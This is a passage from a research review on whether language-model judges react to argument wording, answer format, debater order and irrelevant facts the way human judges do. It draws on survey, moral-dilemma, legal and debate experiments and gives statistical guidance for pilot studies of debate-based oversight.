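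None of the nine models matched the human pattern on all five of the biases tested, and typos or scrambled letters significantly changed every model's answers. Llama 2 70B came closest, but these harmless changes still affected its answers to the questions used for three of the biases. Training the Llama 2 models as chat assistants made them less responsive to changes that sway people and more responsive to changes that don't. In 23 of the 29 comparisons where typos or scrambled letters affected both the original model and its chat version, they affected the chat version more.

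Tjuatja and colleagues also found that how well a model reproduced the spread of human opinions did not predict whether it would react to wording as people do. This shows the difference between matching people's verdicts and matching their sensitivity to wording in a different field from the moral ratings, and with different edits.

The human half of the comparison is weaker because Tjuatja and colleagues did not survey anyone themselves. They assumed that effects from earlier studies would also appear with the Pew questions, and they checked the direction of each effect without comparing its size to human data. The models they tested are also three years old. Their lasting contribution is the design, which includes edits that aren't known to move people alongside edits that are. Researchers who test only the second kind can't tell whether a model reacts to every edit.

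For *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) collected new answers from both people and models. In their first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. People often prefer doing nothing to acting in moral dilemmas, and the models shared this preference more strongly. This would count as agreement in the four-cell table, even though the models' reaction was larger.

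In the second study, with 474 people, the researchers rephrased the dilemmas so that the same decision required a "yes" in one version and a "no" in the other. Most models leaned towards "no" in both, which reversed their advice, while people's decisions changed much less. A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to training for use as a chatbot. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had them, but neither the version without that training nor Centaur did. Centaur therefore resembled people in this test, though it did not when an edit replaced a neighbor with a mosquito. Its success here may have little to do with the human data it learned from, since the model without any fine-tuning succeeded too. A researcher who had validated Centaur on the yes-or-no rephrasings would have been wrong to trust it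 on edits that change meaning.

### The bias in newer models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) repeated the yes-or-no test on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Varying their reasoning settings produced 23 configurations, which together gave about 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas. Huang collected no new human answers, so the study updates only the model half of the comparison.

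A model that answers "no" to both versions might dislike the word "yes", might prefer whichever option comes second on the page, or might prefer to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang separated the first two by also reversing the printed order. Let d₁ be the difference in how often the model supports a course of action when doing so requires "yes" and when it requires "no", with "yes" printed first. Let d₂ be the same difference with "no" printed first. Then

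effect of position = (d₁ − d₂)/2, and effect of the word = (d₁ + d₂)/2.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91, meaning the model was 91 percentage points less likely to support the same course of action when doing so required answering "yes". The word accounted for 70 of those points and its position for 21. The two effects work against each other when "no" is printed first, so the gap in that order was about 49 points. An experimenter who used only one order would have misjudged the effect of the wording by about 21 points.

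GPT-5.6-Luna, set to use no reasoning, seemed almost unbiased in the same test, with a difference of −8 points that could have been due to chance. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. With these labels, the model favoured affirming whatever the question proposed by 42 points. An aversion to the word "yes" could have hidden this bias in the yes-or-no format. All 23 configurations had at least one such bias, so the problem has not disappeared with newer models.

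Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral choices. If people ignore such labels, as seems likely, researchers who give people one set and the model another will mistake the model's reaction to the labels for a difference in judgement.

To avoid the problem, the judge can write its decision in its own words, and another model can record which option it chose. Huang tried this with recording models from two families, which agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both had scored. The median correlation between the decisions and the models' views, as measured by numerical ratings, was 0.87. A debate judge could likewise say which debater was right in its own words instead of choosing a letter.

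### Why equal susceptibility can produce unequal shifts

People and a model may react differently to an edit even if it pushes both equally hard. Huang's formula for a forced choice shows how. Let θ be the judge's leaning, from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), m the strength of a push from the wording, and s how gradually the judge's answers change as the leaning changes. The probability of answering in favour is

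p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

with a plus sign when the wording pushes towards that answer and a minus sign when it pushes away.

In this example, m = 0.1. A judge with s = 0.1 switches sharply from one answer to the other, while a judge with s = 0.5 switches gradually. The table gives the difference between the two wordings in percentage points.

| | Evenly balanced case (θ = 0) | Clear case (θ = 0.4) |
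|---|---|---|
| Sharp judge (s = 0.1) | 46 | 4 |
| Gradual judge (s = 0.5) | 10 | 9 |

Huang fitted the formula only to models, but it suggests a problem with comparing them to people. Readers disagree, so in almost any debate some of them will be close to changing their minds, and as a group they behave like the gradual judge. A model that nearly always repeats its verdict behaves like the sharp one. Even if the push were the same throughout, the model would seem less than half as sensitive as people on clear cases and more than four times as sensitive on evenly balanced ones.

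Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people and models on debates that are about equally close for both, or by collecting degrees of confidence as well as choices. They should also check whether verdicts in close cases are easier to change. Lukassen and colleagues found this in the decision models they tested, and earlier survey research found the same in people. But in the nine older models that Tjuatja and colleagues tested, the biased wordings were less likely to have a significant effect on questions where the model had been uncertain.

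### Irrelevant facts that sway judges

In legal experiments, people reacted to something they should have ignored and a model did not. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked US federal judges to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The judges spent 55 minutes on the materials. The researchers varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

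Precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, while the 31 judges whose results they used for comparison showed the opposite pattern. Several attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge failed. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by a language model and edited by Posner and Saran, these attempts included asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to take sympathy into account. GPT-4o acknowledged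 the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

GPT-4o came closer than the professional judges to treating the sympathy edit as an ideal judge would, but it failed as a stand-in for the professionals. That failure would harm debate research, because someone using GPT-4o to screen edits would have dropped the sympathetic description as harmless and kept the change in precedent, which had no detectable effect on the professionals.

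In a lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), Posner suggested that the gap exists because models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what moves judges. The written reasons in the original experiment fit this explanation. They also suggest that asking human judges in a debate study why they chose a side is a poor way to learn whether an edit influenced them.

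One group of people can also be a poor stand-in for another. *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024) compares the 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools on the same case. The students followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as GPT-4o later did. Whether GPT-4o reacts like people therefore depends on which people it is compared with. A debate study has to specify whether its human judges are members of the public, trained annotators or experts, and test the model against that group.

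The judge experiment had only about 16 judges for each defendant, so the margin of error on the difference in their decisions is more than 30 percentage points either way. The effect of sympathy could have been much smaller or larger than the estimate, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The contrast with the students is more secure because a direct test rejected the possibility that both groups responded in the same way, though all these results come from a single case.

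### From surveys, dilemmas and appeals to debates

The findings on answer format apply most directly to debate judging. A debate judge also receives a question and two labelled options, so the biases that Huang measured could affect its verdict independently of what the debaters say. Asking "Which debater is right?" avoids some of the problems with "Is the first debater right?", because neither answer affirms or rejects a proposal. The experimenter still has to swap the debaters' labels and their order, for people as well as for the model.

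Surveys and moral dilemmas tell us less about the effects of editing arguments. A moral scenario is a single sentence, so one changed word is hard for a person to miss. In a debate of several pages, a tired reader might miss the same change when a model would not, which would reverse the pattern that Schröder and colleagues found. A debate also has an opponent, who can point out that an expedited passport does not take two months, or that an appeal to seasoned travellers proves nothing. Such replies could weaken an edit's effect on people and on models by different amounts.

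Survey and moral questions also have no agreed answer to show which reaction was mistaken. Researchers can instead choose debate questions with known answers and check whether an edit moves each kind of judge towards the truth or away from it. A rewrite might shift the verdicts of a model and a group of people by ten points each, but make the model more accurate and the people less so. Researchers who relied on the model would then wrongly conclude that the rewrite helps people judge accurately.

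The appeal is the closest to a debate, since the judges read competing briefs on one issue and had to decide for one side. But its irrelevant detail was about the defendant, whereas a debater trained to win would look for details that made its own argument appealing. The defendant's character appears to have swayed the federal judges despite their years of practice at separating legal arguments from sympathy. People recruited to judge debates will usually lack that practice, so a description that GPT-4o treats as irrelevant is worth testing on them.

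## Checking how model judges differ from people in debates

Three studies have tested both human and model judges on debates or debate speeches. They compared debate with other formats, judges with different beliefs, or speeches from different sources. None reworded an argument while holding the rest of the debate fixed, so they are only indirect evidence about edits. Liu and colleagues came closer by changing the style of whole speeches in their detective stories. The studies are still a useful check, because if a model responds to whole debates differently from people, there is less reason to trust it when only a few words change.

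### What happened to accuracy after a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested non-experts on ten scientific and technical topics, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers used this choice to form roughly equal-sized groups of participants with true and false beliefs.

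Participants then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one answer in three turns of up to 100 words. Finally, they answered the narrower question again.

The study included 507 people in five formats. In one format, 92 people read a debate and judged it alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), because 19 people switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it. Among 80 people who instead questioned a single adviser defending one of the answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance.

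The typical gain from debate is probably smaller than 16 points. The 92 readers started below the 50% expected from guessing, and below every other group in the study, so part of the rise may be a return to the average. Two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the correct answer and 25 switching away from it.

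The models' results varied more. Each of five commercial models judged almost 200 debates from the same collection. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068, so the fall could be chance). GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Three small open models all became less accurate, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. A researcher who replaced human judges with GPT-5.2 would have concluded that these debates help judges, but with Claude Sonnet 4 might have concluded that the debates mislead them.

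### How much the judge already knows

These figures reflect what the judges already knew as well as how they reacted to argument. The models began with far more correct answers, probably because the true statements were in their training data. A model that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points, whereas the 92 human readers could have gained almost 59. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. That would explain why model judges did benefit in an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), where only the debaters could read the source text.

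Starting accuracy can even reverse the result for two judges who react identically. Let a be a judge's accuracy before the debate, c the share of its wrong answers that the debate corrects, and l the share of its right answers that the debate overturns. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − a × l.

The 92 readers corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers and lost four of their 38 right ones, so the correction rate c was 0.35 and the loss rate l was 0.11. These rates account for the observed gain of 16 points from a starting accuracy of 41.3%. A judge with the same rates that started from 85% would lose about 4 points, because it would have many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct. With the rates for all 324 readers, it would lose about 8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6 points, which is between these two estimates.

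The table applies the same calculation to the commercial models, using the numbers of switches that Carro and colleagues report.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judging alone | 41% → 58% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| People, all three groups | 48% → 59% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
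| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |

Like people, GPT-5.2 became more accurate overall, but it almost never switched away from a right answer, which people did fairly often. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to differ most from people, yet it switched away from right answers about as often as they did.

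The table does not remove the confound. The models had few wrong answers, so the shares in the third column are rough, and those answers may have concerned unusually hard questions. Many of the people were probably guessing, and it is easier to change someone's mind about a guess than about something they know. People who actually started with 85% of their answers right might therefore lose fewer right answers than these readers did. A fairer test would use questions that neither people nor models can answer in advance, such as questions about unpublished documents, and would ask each judge for an answer before the debate to confirm that they can't.

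The same problem affects tests of edits. Suppose a rewrite makes the case for a false answer more appealing, and the model's verdict stays the same. The model may have detected the flaws in the rewritten argument, or it may have already had the correct answer and given the argument little weight. Only the first explanation would make the verdict a useful guide to how the rewrite affects people who don't know the answer.

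### Telling a model what to believe

Carro and colleagues also tried to match the models' starting point to people's by telling each model judge to hold either the true or the false general belief, then repeating the debates. This brought the models' average starting accuracy close to 50%, but the two groups of model judges did not behave like the corresponding groups of people.

| Judge | True belief, before and after | False belief, before and after |
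|---|---|---|
| People, judging alone | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |

People who started with the false belief gained more than the other group, although neither group's change was significant on its own. Debate pushed GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief the prompt had given it. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same tendency, but its changes within each group could be due to chance. Averaging the two groups hides this pattern, because GPT-5.2's overall accuracy only rose from 51.5% to 52.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average gain of 10 points matches that of the 324 human readers, but it came from judges with much more extreme starting positions.

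The prompts seem to have made the models more consistent in their beliefs than people are. People's answers to the narrower questions matched their general beliefs 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the prompted models. The instructions also told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may therefore reflect how models balance conflicting instructions rather than how they respond to arguments.

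In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave model judges fuller descriptions of real people. They first recruited Americans with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Two copies of GPT-4o debated factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Participants could question the debaters between rounds before judging each claim. Over 448 sessions, human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and each belief group gained about 7 points.

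The researchers then used GPT-4o as the judge, with and without a persona. Each persona gave the age, politics, religion and other characteristics of a human participant, along with that person's answers to questions about COVID-19. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost exactly as often as people. With a persona, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters were also given the persona and 77.3% if they were not.

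The model judges were more accurate than the people they were supposed to imitate. Rahman and colleagues present this as a promising sign for AI supervision, but it means the models failed as a way to predict human verdicts.

The verdicts themselves matched less well than the similar accuracy of people and plain GPT-4o suggests. The two gave the same verdict on 67.9% of claims. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would already agree on

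0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of claims, so the observed agreement was only about 10 points better than that. Adding personas left agreement at 66.1%. Because the persona judges were more accurate, unrelated mistakes would have produced about 61% agreement, which reduces the margin to roughly 5 points.

These rates may understate how closely the model matches human judges. The researchers reran each claim with the model as judge, and its questions may have led the debaters to say different things from what the person had read. Two people might not agree much more often than this, and it is hard to say how far the model fell short without knowing how often they do.

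Personas did help in another format. When a single adviser argued for one answer, they raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%.

Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 human judges from an earlier round because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their answers well. A model that matched these judges might still be poor at predicting the verdicts of less careful readers.

### Which debater comes first

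In both studies, the order of the debaters affected some model judges. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first, but only 42.4% of the time when it came second. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 27.3%. The open models therefore lost accuracy mainly when the argument for the correct answer came second. With assigned beliefs, order did not significantly affect Claude Sonnet 4.

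Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy depended on whether the correct debater spoke first, and that Qwen2.5-7B was less affected. But in experiments by Carro and colleagues, which used a different debate format, order strongly affected Qwen2.5-7B. When told to hold the true belief, it was right 86.2% of the time with the correct argument first and 58.3% with it second. Testing for order effects in one debate format is therefore not enough to justify using a judge in another.

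Both comparisons cover only models. If people are equally sensitive to order, correcting for it only in the model would make the two appear to differ when they don't. A human study therefore needs enough readers in each order to compare the results.

### Confidence and discussion

Changes in confidence could reveal the effect of an edit too weak to change a verdict, but people's and models' confidence behaved differently in these debates. Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, average confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9 as accuracy improved. In a larger pool of debate readers, answers given with a confidence of at least 85 were also more accurate, with 75% correct compared with 61% of all answers.

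GPT-5.2 also became more accurate, but its confidence stayed at 87. With no assigned belief, the confidence of GPT-4o and the two Gemini models changed by less than a point. When the researchers assigned a belief, every commercial model's confidence fell after the debate, including in groups whose accuracy improved. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges assigned the false belief went from 4% to 20% correct, while their confidence fell from 94 to 88.

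People and Claude Sonnet 4 differed most when they received advice from a single adviser. People's confidence rose from 57 to 73, although their accuracy did not improve. The model's confidence fell from 85 to 81 as it became less accurate. A researcher relying on the model would have missed the danger that a single adviser makes people more confident but no more accurate.

If a model's confidence falls five points after an edit, people's confidence may therefore not fall by the same amount. Before using confidence to compare how models and people react to edits, researchers should check whether both report it in a similar way on unedited debates.

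Carro and colleagues also tested mixed panels, in which 105 people each read a debate, answered, and then discussed it with two model judges, one told to hold the true belief and the other the false one. Nobody told the participants what kind of partner they had. Human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% after the discussion, a change that could easily be chance. The discussion cancelled most of what the models had gained from the debate. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 88.4% for models with the true belief and from 32.6% to 24.4% for those with the false belief.

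At every stage, accuracy differed by 62 to 66 points between models prompted with true beliefs and those prompted with false ones, compared with 27 to 32 points between the equivalent groups of people. The camps in a panel simulated with these prompts would disagree far more than those in the human panel it represents. People's confidence rose throughout, from 63 to 76, while the models' stayed between 84 and 89.

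People and model judges also differed when they voted in groups. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes, and the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. For panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, it rose only from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not significant, and panels of seven did no better. A vote among copies of one model therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a human jury would gain from adding members.

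### Rating speeches alike

Ratings of single speeches allow a more detailed comparison, because they show how good a judge thinks each speech is, not only who won. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics that IBM researchers had collected to evaluate Project Debater, a system built to debate people. Human experts had delivered 152 of the speeches, and automated methods had produced the rest, including some by GPT-2, an early language model. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Sternlicht and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to 23 models.

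Researchers tested whether a model could replace a human rater by measuring agreement between pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, then replacing one person in each pair with the model and measuring again. They used weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and penalizes large differences more than small ones. Some models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B's agreement with people was slightly higher.

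Which models seemed most similar to human judges depended on the measure. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the larger Llama-3.1-70B because its scores were spread more like people's. But the larger model ranked the speeches in an order closer to that of the average human ratings.

Even the models that ranked speeches well tended to give lower scores than people did, especially to machine-made speeches. Qwen-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. The gap between the two kinds of speech was therefore about 2.5 points in the model's scores, compared with less than a point in people's.

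In a two-sided debate, a judge that marks every speech down by the same amount would still pick the same winner. But exaggerating the gap between good and bad speeches makes lopsided debates look more lopsided. If a strong model judges debates the way it judges these speeches, a small edit to the weaker side could change people's verdicts but not the model's.

Agreement about which speeches are good is also weak evidence of similar reactions to edits, since a GPT-2 speech differs from an expert's much more than two versions of one speech differ from each other. In an invented example, a debater adds a fake citation to each of three speeches.

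| Speech | People, original | People, edited | Model, original | Model, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Strong | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The citation makes every speech more convincing to people and less convincing to the model, even though both rank the originals identically and the edited speeches identically, and their ratings across all six texts have a correlation of 0.93. To discover this, a researcher has to compare how each judge's rating changes from the original to the edited version. Sternlicht and colleagues had only one version of each speech, so no one can calculate these changes from their data, however closely the ratings agree.

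## Using model judges to choose edits and plan a human study

A model can rank speeches as people do but react in the opposite way to a fake citation, so its verdicts are weak evidence of how people would judge. A pilot is less demanding because researchers use the model's verdicts only to choose which edits to test on people. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "simulate-then-validate".

Researchers running such a pilot write more edits than they can test on people, have model judges read them, and select some. They then publish a plan for the human study and run the study. Liu and colleagues followed a similar process for their debates about detective stories, but they replaced failed edits with new versions instead of choosing from a longer list. They published the models' verdicts on the 68 final debates but not on the discarded versions, so readers can see only part of how the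 selection worked.

### Writing the edits

Liu and colleagues started with one unedited debate for each of four stories. In each debate, the two sides describe the facts, accuse different suspects, and then answer each other. They made 16 edited versions of each debate by applying four styles to either side, with two versions of each combination. They changed only the edited side's accusation and rebuttal, and kept the opening descriptions and all of the opponent's turns the same.

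Keeping the opponent's turns fixed means that any change in the verdict must come from the edited turns. It also means that the opponent never responds to the edit. If the edit adds a false dilemma, the opponent's rebuttal can't point it out, because it was written for the original argument. The human results therefore describe the effect of an edit that nobody challenges directly, and a live opponent might weaken that effect.

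A model then graded both sides on six criteria, including clarity, evidence and logic, and each side had to score at least 27 out of 30. A check like this keeps an edited speech from losing simply because it is badly written. But it may also favor speeches whose fallacies the grading model missed or penalized only lightly, since an obvious fallacy should lower a speech's logic score.

### Running the models

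The six model judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5.4. An edited debate passed if at least one judge moved to the edited side and none moved away. Liu and colleagues regenerated each failed debate until a version passed.

In the final set, 97 of the 384 verdicts on edited debates moved to the edited side, and 38 of the 64 edited debates passed because of a single model. The selection depended much more on some models than on others. Verdicts moved 24 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23 times for GPT-5.4, but only four times for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

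Whether an edit passed also depended on which models could still change their verdict in the direction it pushed. In the story about a stolen school trophy, five of the six models favoured the second speaker before any edit. An edit that helped the second speaker could therefore pass only if the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its verdict, so the panel in effect had one judge. Gemini changed its verdict in all eight debates that were kept.

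Random variation is a further problem, because the published results contain only one verdict per model for each debate. In the story about a missing quarterback, GPT-5.4 chose the first speaker in the unedited debate and in all eight debates that edited the first side, and it chose the second speaker in all eight that edited the second side. A model choosing almost at random could produce much the same record as one that responds to every edit, because a new version replaced any debate in which the model happened to move away from the edited side, while debates in which it moved towards that side were likely to pass.

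A simple calculation shows how easily a useless edit can pass. Suppose the six models split three against three on the unedited debate, and each has a 5% chance of changing its verdict for no reason. The edit passes if at least one of the three models on the other side moves and the three already on the edited side all stay:

(1 − 0.95³) × 0.95³ ≈ 0.12.

About 12% of useless edits would pass on the first attempt. If each attempt is independent, 48% would pass within five attempts.

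Researchers can guard against this by having each model read both versions several times and counting a change in verdict only if it exceeds the model's usual variation between readings of the same version. They should then run the selected debates again and discard the verdicts used for selection. An edit that passed by luck will usually show a smaller effect the second time.

### Edits that the models miss

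Suppose researchers write 200 edits, 20 of which would change people's verdicts. The models flag 60% of those 20 and 20% of the other 180.

| | Changes people's verdicts | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the models | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Of the 48 flagged edits, 12 (25%) change people's verdicts, compared with 10% of the original list. The researchers can test a quarter as many edits and still find more than half of those that change people's verdicts. This works well for someone who only wants a few edits that are likely to sway people.

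Using a model judge to choose edits is less suitable for showing that a debate judge is safe from small edits, because eight harmful edits never reach a human reader.

The usual remedy is to test a random sample of the unflagged edits as well. With 30 of the 152, the chance of drawing none of the eight is

(122 × 121 × … × 115) / (152 × 151 × … × 145) ≈ 0.16,

or about one in six. Researchers would need to draw 47 to reduce this chance below 5%.

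Even that assumes the human tests are error-free. If each test detects a real effect 80% of the time, the chance of finding none of the eight in a sample of 30 rises to about one in four. Each test of a useless edit also has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the 30 tests would produce about 1.4 false positives on average, slightly more than the expected number of real discoveries. A positive result among the unflagged edits therefore needs a second test with new readers.

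The 60% and 20% are invented, and nobody has measured the corresponding rates for edits to debates. The best available evidence comes from attempts to predict the results of social science experiments.

### How well models predict human experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer as members of the public would, once for each version of the materials, and compared the simulated answers between versions. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

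The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations remained high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published results is unlikely to explain them. However, the predicted effects were consistently too large. Correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes other limits of the 2024 work, including low correlations for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups.

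The megastudies are probably a better guide to debate research than the figure of 0.85. An archive of 70 experiments contains some treatments that matter a lot and others that hardly matter, and a model can earn a high correlation by telling these apart. The edits in a debate study are much more alike. Let r be the correlation in the archive, and suppose the predictions for a set of edits are spread only a fraction u as widely, while the errors stay the same size. The correlation becomes

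ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

With r = 0.85 and u = 1/3, it falls to 0.47. A model at that level can still do better than choosing edits at random, but it will often rank them in the wrong order.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) reports the comparison across 156 experiments mentioned earlier, which used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Participants in each experiment had read a short scenario and responded to it, and the researchers collected as many model responses as there had been human ones. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the significant main effects, depending on the model, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Effects in the models were about two to three times as large as in people.

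The models also produced significant results for 68% to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, so a researcher who flagged every edit that had a significant effect on a model would flag useful and useless edits about equally often. If both rates were 75%, the researcher would flag 15 of the 20 edits that work and 135 of the 180 that don't, so 10% of the flagged edits would be useful, the same share as among all 200 edits.

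Cui and colleagues suggest a more favourable reading, in which some of the extra effects are real and the human studies were too noisy to detect them. Models don't get tired or distracted, and their answers vary less. Lower variation makes the standardized effect larger even when the average response moves by the same amount. For example, an edit might raise a speech's average rating by 0.3 points with both human and model judges. The standardized effect would be 0.2 if the human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, and 0.5 if the model's had a standard deviation of 0.6. With 100 ratings per version, only the model's result would be statistically significant.

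Statistical significance is a bad criterion for choosing which edits to test with human judges. It is better to rank edits by how much they shift the model judges' verdicts and test as many from the top as the budget allows. Model judges overestimate these shifts, but this doesn't affect the ranking as long as they overestimate every shift by a similar factor.

Cui and colleagues also had to rewrite the prompts for 35.3% of the studies, for example because the models had ignored an important part of the scenario. The studies that needed no rewriting had similar success rates, so the rewriting probably didn't distort the overall results. But a debate pilot is partly meant to test whether judges notice an edit, and a prompt that directs a model's attention to the edit would make the model a poor guide to how an ordinary reader would respond. GPT-4 also reproduced 76.8% of the main effects in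 studies without race as a variable, but only 41.5% in studies with it. In debates about race, a pilot with model judges could therefore miss many edits that change people's verdicts.

Researchers running a debate pilot should choose models by how well they predict verdict shifts on a few edits that people have already judged, rather than by how human their verdicts on unedited debates look. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) tested three models using a cross-national experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. How closely the models' simulated responses resembled human responses was only weakly related to how accurately the models predicted the treatment effects. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic responses sometimes made the predictions less accurate. The same pattern appeared in two more experiments with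 20,785 participants.

### An early move from model judges to people

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used model judges to develop their debaters before showing the debates to people. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The researchers adjusted the prompts and settings to make the debaters win more often with a model judge. The debaters also wrote 16 versions of each argument, and people read only the version that a model chose as most persuasive.

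The human study took more than a thousand hours of judging. The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21 after a training and test phase, chosen by how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their answers. The researchers avoided selecting for accuracy because a real oversight system may have no correct answers to check against.

| Format | Model judges correct | People correct |
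|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, assigned either answer | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judges put the three formats in the right order and predicted the gain from debate over no help, which was 28 points for both models and people. But they overestimated the advantage of debate over a single adviser, which was 22 points for models and 10 for people, because a single adviser helped people much more than it helped the models.

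This would have affected the sample size of a human study. Detecting a rise from 54% to 76% takes about 70 independent judgements in each format, while detecting a rise from 78% to 88% takes about 220. Researchers who relied on the size of the model result would have recruited about a third of the people they needed.

Khan and colleagues compared whole formats, which differ far more than two wordings of one argument. Their results support using model judges to decide which formats to test in a human trial, but give weaker support for using model judges to choose between similar edits.

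### Deciding how many readers to recruit

The number of readers depends on the smallest shift the study should be able to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of readers who choose one side in two separate groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

readers. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

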